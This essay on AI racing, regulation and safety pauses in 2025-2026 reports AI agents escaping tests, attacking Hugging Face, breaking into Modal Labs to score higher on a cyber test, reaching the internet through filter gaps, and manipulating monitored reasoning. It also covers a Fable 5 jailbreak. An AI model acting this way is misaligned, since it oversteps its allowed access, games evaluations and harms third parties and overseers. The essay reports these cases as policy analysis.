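Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less certain about what the winner would gain. They accept that it might be a decisive advantage, but note that other analysts expect countermeasures to protect nuclear forces, or spies to copy the winner's work. At most one side can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. There could also be no winner, if the race leads to war or to an AI that nobody controls.

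An example with invented numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a government values winning with its AI under control at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.7 and a loss of control at 0. It can race and be sure of finishing first, or hold back and let the rival win.

| What the government believes | Highest risk of losing control it will accept |
|---|---|
| The rival would win safely | 30% |
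| The rival would win, but with a 20% risk of losing control itself | 44% |
| The rival would win safely, and its victory is worth only 0.2 | 80% |
| The rival would win safely, but would sabotage half of all attempts to beat it, leaving the government with 0.5 | 10% |

The second row shows that a government will take more risks if it believes its rival is reckless, even when that belief is wrong. In the last row, the threat of sabotage makes the government more cautious, but only because a failed attempt leaves it worse off than losing would have. If sabotage just put it back in second place, with 0.7, it would still accept a 30% risk.

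Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China might begin to race if it came to believe the story. The United States does not always act as if it were in a race for total victory either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to let its main rival buy these chips if it expected the first country to reach superintelligence to dominate the world.

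Some people think racing is safer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to improve safety. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that a longer lead allows more safety. But Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States could do so, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way.

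### Investment, jobs and concentrated interests

Governments also compete for data centres, laboratories and the jobs and taxes they bring. A state with strict rules may lose these to a neighbour, whose residents still benefit if the rules prevent a catastrophe. This externality gives each government a reason to regulate less than all of them together would want.

Governments face the most pressure to loosen a rule when a company can escape it by moving. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies AI in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so a company can avoid it only by giving up customers there. A small state that regulates local laboratories has much less power than the government of a large market that regulates what companies sell there. Governments of large markets still worry about investment, since a company may delay launching its products there or hire elsewhere.

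Lobbying works through a different imbalance, which the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The rule is well worth having, since it would bring $3 billion in benefits for $1 billion in costs. But each company has a good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon writing to a legislator to gain $10. With AI, the public's gain is also uncertain and may be years away.

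Companies' political spending has grown quickly. OpenAI reported $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 a network of political committees called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light national rules in place of state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Some company spending supports stricter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

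These sums indicate how much the companies think is at stake, but they don't measure how many votes the money changes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry had wanted the moratorium. Lobbying may have more effect on how legislators see the problem than on how they vote. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying behind the story of a race with China comes from technology companies. They compare these companies to earlier groups that had inside information and something to gain from exaggerating a foreign threat. If they are right, some of the apparent pressure from rivalry between states began as lobbying.

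### Which rules governments have loosened

Some of the best-known moves against AI rules since 2025 have had little or no legal effect so far.

| Date | Move | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI | Ended the order's requirement that developers give the government safety test results |
| August 2025 | Colorado postponed its law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Moved the start from February to June 2026 |
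| December 2025 | Trump signed an order against state AI laws | Directed federal agencies to challenge the laws, but repealed none |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI law took effect with a grace period | Delayed fines by at least a year |
| June 2026 | Two members of the US House published a draft that would override some state laws for three years | None unless Congress passes it |
| June 2026 | The EU amended its AI Act | Delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 |

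The December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The administration argued that companies could not sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules, and that this burden would help China. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order; only Congress, or an agency Congress has given the power, can override one. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even so, the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant can discourage a state from passing a law.

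The House draft, written by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, shows that overriding state laws is not always the same as deregulation. It would override state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Rigorous audits could mean stricter rules for frontier developers than before, but if the audits were weak, the states could do little about it for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

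The EU's delay is binding, but it mainly affects high-risk systems. Rules for systems such as AI that employers use to choose staff will start 16 months late, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will start a year late. The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on schedule in August 2026.

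The European Parliament approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), gives preventing legal uncertainty as a reason for the delay. The same amendment banned tools that create fake nude images of people and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that national governments gave final approval later that month.

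A company that follows the EU's official technical standards can presume that it complies with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, two months after the main high-risk rules would have begun, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026). Without standards, companies would have had to guess what regulators wanted, and might have spent a lot of money without making anyone safer. A short delay was therefore reasonable, but it also harms people the rules would have protected, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty system, and rewards everyone who was slow to prepare.

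Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU should have rewritten the requirements instead of just delaying them. If she is right, the rules will be just as burdensome in 2027.

The American claim that state AI laws cost a lot and do little for safety is harder to judge, because the Trump administration began its campaign against them before many had taken effect. When Trump signed his order, California's law on frontier AI would not take effect for another three weeks, so nobody could yet know what it would cost or prevent.

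### How OpenAI changed its mind about SB 53

That law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, began as Senate Bill 53. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after strong opposition from much of the industry. SB 53 asks mainly for openness. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, sets out what it requires of AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more:

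- They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks by AI acting alone, and AI that escapes human control.
- They must describe how they protect their models from theft and tampering.
- They must generally report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

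The law also protects some whistleblowers and lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. It does not set a level of risk above which a company must stop.

Meta and OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, while Anthropic endorsed it. Opponents warned of a patchwork of state rules. In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they already met federal or European commitments. This was a reasonable request if those commitments were equivalent to the bill's requirements, but some were voluntary. Newsom signed the bill in September.

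A year after that letter, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In July 2026, its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack, though the law did not require it to. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

OpenAI now wants developers to monitor their models for potentially serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would not obviously cover a model that misled its own developer or sabotaged safety research without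 accessing anyone else's systems.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a suspicion that the request would help OpenAI keep its lead. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, pointed out that large companies can absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than some competitors. If the new rules required $100 million of engineering work a year from every company they covered, the cost would be 0.5% of revenue for a company that earned $20 billion, but 10% for one that earned $1 billion. If the rules also kept the law's revenue threshold, the smallest start-ups would be exempt, and the cost would be largest relative to revenue for companies just above the threshold.

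The burden on smaller rivals is lighter if the cost grows with the amount of computing a company does, as with OpenAI's estimate of a 20% compute cost for one layer of monitoring. A rival with a tenth of the computing power would then pay about a tenth as much. OpenAI says its safeguards required both "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of compute, so the rules would probably disadvantage smaller rivals somewhat, but less than the first calculation suggests.

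OpenAI also had a less aggressive commercial reason. It had already accepted expensive safeguards after the attack, and a law would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by doing without them. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the law would lower the reward for defecting while others cooperate. A company would make the same request whether it wanted a safer industry or wanted to stop losing money to careless rivals, and OpenAI may want both. It also had a reputation to repair. Its motives would be easier to judge from the details of its lobbying. If it supported simpler duties for smaller developers, or rules that went beyond what it already does, the suspicion would be harder to sustain.

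Whatever its motives, OpenAI's change of position shows that a company's interest in regulation can reverse within a year. The rule it fought in 2025 would have added to its costs, but by August 2026 it was already paying many of them.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

California needed a long legislative process to pass SB 53, but the federal government took a frontier model off the market in a few hours. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received an order under export control law. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the more capable model behind it. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all customers to be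 sure of complying.

The government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The company had watched a demonstration in which the jailbreak helped the model find a few simple, already known security flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

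The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also added a classifier to block attempts to exploit security flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

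If Anthropic's account is right, the order prevented very little harm. But the company had an interest in making the jailbreak seem minor, and officials may have known something they could not put in a letter. The form of the order is better evidence of its purpose. Export controls keep technology from foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5. A rule designed to protect the public would have depended on the model's capabilities and how well its safeguards worked, whoever the user was. Still, officials may have used the fastest legal power they had, and the settlement did deal with safeguards.

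### Requests and promises in late 2026

The cryptography dispute is a clearer case of mixed aims. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

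A pause could protect everyone by keeping a new attack from criminals until engineers had repaired the affected systems. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, and it benefits from weaknesses that only it knows about. Both aims call for secrecy at first, but protecting the public later requires the agency to tell people enough to fix the problem. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

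The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks more like ordinary safety policy. (The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".) Trump signed it with leading companies on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start work before they know what to measure. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and angering the White House. That risk may be considerable for companies that want federal contracts and permits.

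On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

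| Measure | Binding? | How it could protect the public | How it could protect a state's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order | Yes, for 18 days | Keeps a model with doubtful safeguards from foreign attackers | Keeps a leading American model from rival states |
| Cryptography request | No | Gives engineers time to repair systems | Leaves secret weaknesses for spies to use |
| White House Accord | No | Outsiders check companies' safety controls | No obvious way |
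| Paris Call | No | Countries and companies learn of incidents sooner | No obvious way |
| EU ban on fake nude images | Yes | Reduces a common form of abuse | No obvious way |

In the American cases, the government used its legal power where its own advantage was also at stake, but relied on promises to get audits. This could be a coincidence, since there are only a few cases. Even an administration that cared only about public safety might have done the same, because export control law already exists and Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI.

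### How China treats safety

China's rules on AI have long combined strict political control with help for industry. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots and similar services that would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. That July, the regulator and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which loosened the rules that might have slowed the country's developers. It requires only that companies take effective steps to improve the data, and it exempts systems that they do not offer to the public. But the government kept the requirement that AI uphold "core socialist values", which protects the Communist Party.

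More recently, Chinese officials have paid more attention to the risk of losing control of AI. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that version 3.0 of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, explicitly includes this risk. Officials have also announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called AI safety "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone".

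Chinese companies had done little to document their safety work. Thorbecke, a columnist who covers Asian technology for Bloomberg, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 in which developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%, or about 31 models. In the following weeks several leading companies did more:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with independent tests of the most serious risks.
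- DeepSeek paid an outside group to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews and then released the parameters of GLM-5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its newest leading model and did not publish the parameters of the more powerful version.

Some of these steps also make commercial sense. Alibaba can charge for a model that nobody can download, and a safety report may reassure foreign customers. Moonshot's decision to give up an ability that some customers would have paid for is harder to explain as marketing. A few weeks of better practice are not enough to show a lasting change.

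The Communist Party has reason to worry about AI that nobody controls, which could threaten its hold on power. Thorbecke thinks this makes the party's interest in safety more credible, even though officials publicly dismiss some warnings as American fearmongering. But the same motive also leads to censorship, which does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and it gives the party less reason to guard against AI that obeys it but harms other people.

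Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November. According to the official Chinese summary, the two countries should strengthen communication and keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details.

### Does rivalry lead to looser rules?

The United States and China both loosened and tightened their safety rules as their models improved, so rivalry doesn't simply weaken such rules. Trump played down calls for a slowdown in mid-September 2026, then signed the Accord two weeks later. China added loss of control to its safety framework in the same month.

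The evidence better supports the idea that rivalry influences which rules a government chooses. A government that fears a rival has reason to drop rules that slow its own developers and to add rules that keep its technology from the other side. The campaign against state laws and the Fable 5 order both fit this pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend many measures to keep technology from rivals, including tracking advanced chips and protecting models from theft. They reject a policy of no restrictions as neither credible nor coherent for national security.

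Other cases do not fit the explanation that governments loosen rules to win an AI race. The sale of H200 chips to China helps a rival and benefits an American company, so commercial interests explain it much better. The EU delayed its high-risk rules mainly because of late standards and worries about competitiveness, and it kept the rules for the models that matter most in a race. California tightened its rules even though several of the companies that have to follow them are based there.

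Rivalry can also explain too much. If a looser rule counts as helping a country's developers and a stricter one as protecting its lead, almost any decision fits. The explanation is useful only if it rules something out. It suggests, for example, that neither Washington nor Beijing will impose a burdensome and binding limit on its own developers unless the other does the same. Neither has done so yet. The Accord includes commitments for American companies and none for Chinese ones, but they are light and voluntary, so it is not a counterexample.

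Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains if another, even a rival, loses control of a superintelligent AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch by either side would have endangered both. Rendall and colleagues propose that governments share solutions for keeping AI under control in the same way. Sharing would be easiest for methods that make AI safer without making it more capable. A method that does both would also help a rival catch up, so a government that feared losing the race might keep it secret.

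## What gives companies reasons to keep or add constraints?

A company that loses control of an AI model can suffer for it too, and competition does not always erode safety. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable training twice in about ten weeks, even though its rivals were close behind.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Its AI agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then reviewed the affected work job by job to decide what could safely resume.

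OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The pause had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned RL run stayed on hold while researchers tested their safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

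Astra had no part in the attack, but on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI slowed work on Astra and began to monitor all use of the model with tools, not just its training and tests.

The next failure came on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and "subsequently" paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so the wider pause may have lasted less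 than 11 days.

### What the pauses cost

| Measure | What it affected | Cost that OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause and new security controls | RL on the latest models intended for release, and other research | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
| Hold on the largest run, until 28 August | Future versions of Astra | None |
| New monitoring | Training, tests and some internal use of the strongest models | About 20% of the inference compute monitored |
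| September pause | Training, tests and tool use of the most capable models | "A real competitive cost", with no figure |

The 20% applies only to inference, the computing a model does when it runs. If half of a company's computing were inference that needed this monitoring, its total computing bill would rise by 10%. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. Some of the computing power used for monitoring could also have served paying customers, and OpenAI was short of it at the time. In September, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

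The effect of delay is harder to estimate. The two pauses lasted about 25 days at most, which matters much more to a company with a three-week lead than to one with a six-month lead. Anthropic did not pause at the same time. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

After the pause, OpenAI had a safer model, at least in its own tests. In one evaluation, models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running lines of alignment research, so the pause can explain only part of the improvement.

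### Incident, threshold or outside pressure?

The Hugging Face attack best explains the two-week pause. By the end of July, before OpenAI reported its concerns about Astra, Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause training. The September pause also followed a specific failure. OpenAI had argued that its training was safe because the model could not reach the live internet and monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, but that argument no longer held once an agent had reached the internet.

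The framework better explains the delay to Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". So a voluntary rule did affect a valuable product. The framework did not by itself lead to the other pauses, and OpenAI has since said its safeguards need to go beyond what the framework covers.

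Companies faced strong outside pressure both to slow AI development and to continue it. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not, and President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes". OpenAI announced the wider September pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Pressure may have influenced how broad that pause was or when OpenAI announced it, but it cannot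 explain why OpenAI had already stopped the faulty run.

Anthropic's example complicates all three explanations. Its models had also entered outside systems during tests, and it faced much the same public alarm, but it saw no need to pause in August. It could point out that testers had accidentally given its models internet access, whereas OpenAI's had escaped, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes. Then in November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks without a specific incident, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A company can evidently slow down without an accident, though an accident makes the decision much easier to justify.

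OpenAI also had a selfish reason to improve its containment. A model that breaks out of a test can damage the company's research, expose its secrets and attack its business partners. OpenAI's case is therefore weaker evidence that companies will keep or add constraints that mainly protect strangers.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Courts can make a company pay for harm to other people. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Altman face several suits alleging negligence, wrongful death and defective products. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility, but it introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, faced similar suits. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations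 with its characters, which meant giving up a group of keen users. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the suits were probably one cause among several.

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful before anyone is hurt, but only if the company expects a court to connect the harm to its product and could afford to pay the damages. Liability is therefore a much better deterrent against a defective chatbot than against a catastrophe, which could cause more damage than the company could pay for. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion. The company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

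In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. An order to stop would prevent harm instead of compensating for it, but a judge would have to accept a very broad use of those laws. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage frank warnings, which would hurt safety.

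Insurance can encourage caution before harm occurs because insurers set coverage and prices in advance. They can require tests or charge careful companies less, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. But in late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. An exclusion may make a company more careful because the company bears more of its ordinary losses. It gives the company no added reason to prevent disasters too large for it to pay for, and it removes an outsider who would have inspected the company's work.

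### Customers, staff and the fear of regulation

Large customers can refuse to buy until a supplier gives them the protection they want. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI products, provided they left the built-in filters on. The promise gave Microsoft a reason to maintain good filters and its customers a reason to keep using them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues more broadly that people will not adopt AI they do not trust (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

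But safeguards can also inconvenience customers. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its new checks might interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems, and promised to reduce such interruptions. OpenAI also absorbed the cost of monitoring, which is some evidence against the idea that the market rewards safety, since it could have charged for the monitoring if customers valued it highly. But it may just have thought that an extra fee would look bad so soon after the attack.

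Staff can press for constraints before anyone outside knows there is a problem. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August measures. Several senior people had recently left, including its heads of ethics and safety systems, though not necessarily over safety. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon also resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. But Hubinger thinks Anthropic is doing its best and has stayed, so not all very worried employees threaten to leave.

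A company may also add constraints because it fears that a disaster would bring harsh regulation. The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within a year of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, partly to show that it could police itself. AI companies have a similar interest, since one company's accident can lead to rules for all of them. But each would prefer the others to do most of the work. Fear of regulation can also encourage secrecy as well as care. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that evidence emerged in early September that OpenAI had not disclosed an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

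| Force | Does it act before harm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suits for damages | Mostly after, though the threat can deter | A company cannot pay for a catastrophe |
| Suits to stop development | Yes, if a court agrees | Little legal precedent |
| Insurance | Yes, through conditions and prices | Insurers may exclude the largest risks |
| Corporate customers | Yes, through contracts | They protect mainly themselves |
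| Staff | Yes | Leaving is costly and ends their influence |
| Fear of regulation | Yes, but it usually grows after an accident | Companies can leave the effort to others or hide incidents |

### From one company's pause to limits for all

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". By September 2026 Sutskever's successor, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a way to slow its development.

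In Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, the case rests largely on monitoring. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, so they read the reasoning it writes down while it works. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to disguise it, and hides it from users for the same reason. (Hiding it also makes it harder for rivals to copy the model, a case where safety and commercial interest agree.)

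Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he also wants governments to turn companies' voluntary frameworks into mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors or public bodies.

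The essay is unusually direct about a structural incentive. OpenAI concentrates on automating AI research because Pachocki believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". In the next paragraph, he adds that this does not mean he thinks a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers collectively.

Kahn finds the argument circular, because Pachocki also says the world needs much smarter models quickly to defend against dangerous AI. The two positions are compatible if a developer gives strong models to defenders first and slows down whenever it cannot monitor the next one. But Pachocki gives no rule for deciding when the need for defence outweighs doubts about monitoring, and a company under pressure could always say that it does.

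OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

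OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. If the probability were one in two, the perplexity would be 2, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the test text. But it is a poor guide to what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in the summer. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they break into computers, so regulators would need other tests too.

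### How a binding rule changes the choice

The following numbers are invented. Two equally good AI companies each have a business worth 100 and must decide whether to pause for safety work. A pause costs a company 5 in delayed sales. If only one pauses, it also loses business worth 15 to the other. Each company that continues creates a risk of disaster that costs both companies 10.

| | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from continuing |
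|---|---|---|
| Rival pauses, no rule | 95 | 105 |
| Rival continues, no rule | 70 | 80 |
| Rival pauses, expected penalty of 15 for continuing | 95 | 90 |
| Rival continues, expected penalty of 15 for continuing | 70 | 65 |

Without a rule, each company gains 10 by continuing, whether or not its rival pauses, so both continue and end up with 80. If a rule adds an expected penalty of 15 for continuing, each does better to pause, and both get 95. A profit-seeking company might therefore sincerely ask for a rule that restricts it.

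### Verification, outsiders, antitrust and thresholds

The expected penalty depends on the chance of being caught. If the fine is 30 and inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected penalty is 15, more than the 10 a company gains by continuing, so the rule works. If they catch only a quarter, the expected penalty is 7.5, and both companies cheat.

Inspectors could probably spot a very large training run from its chips and electricity use. They would have much more trouble spotting small experiments, or training that a company called something else. OpenAI's pause let smaller runs continue, so "pause" would need a careful definition. Developers also cannot always see what happens on their own machines. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all of the training and other work in which models used tools.

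A company outside the agreement can also remove the incentive to follow it. Suppose a third company continues, takes 15 from each company that pauses, and adds 10 to the expected damage for everyone. Two companies that obey the rule now get 70 each, the same as if they both ignored it. If the outsider is less capable and takes only 5 from each, they get 80 by obeying, so the rule still benefits them. An agreement among the leading American companies could therefore last while others were well behind, but Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap.

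Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. Rivals who agree to delay products can look much like a cartel, and good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Companies can usually share safety research or help write a technical standard. They can also lobby together for a law, which is legally much safer than the coordinated voluntary pause that Altman discussed with his staff in September. A government could grant an exemption, but it would have to make sure that companies did not use the exemption to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

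Vague thresholds would leave even an honest company unsure of its duties. OpenAI's November proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, since rivals would have to negotiate the details anyway. But a limit that can rise as confidence in safety grows will restrain nobody if each company judges that confidence for itself.

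### What is an offer to pause worth?

A company risks very little by saying it will pause if everyone else does. If it doubts that the others will ever agree, it can make the offer, keep racing, and get credit for concern it may not have. A sincere company would make the same offer, so outsiders cannot judge a company's sincerity from the offer alone.

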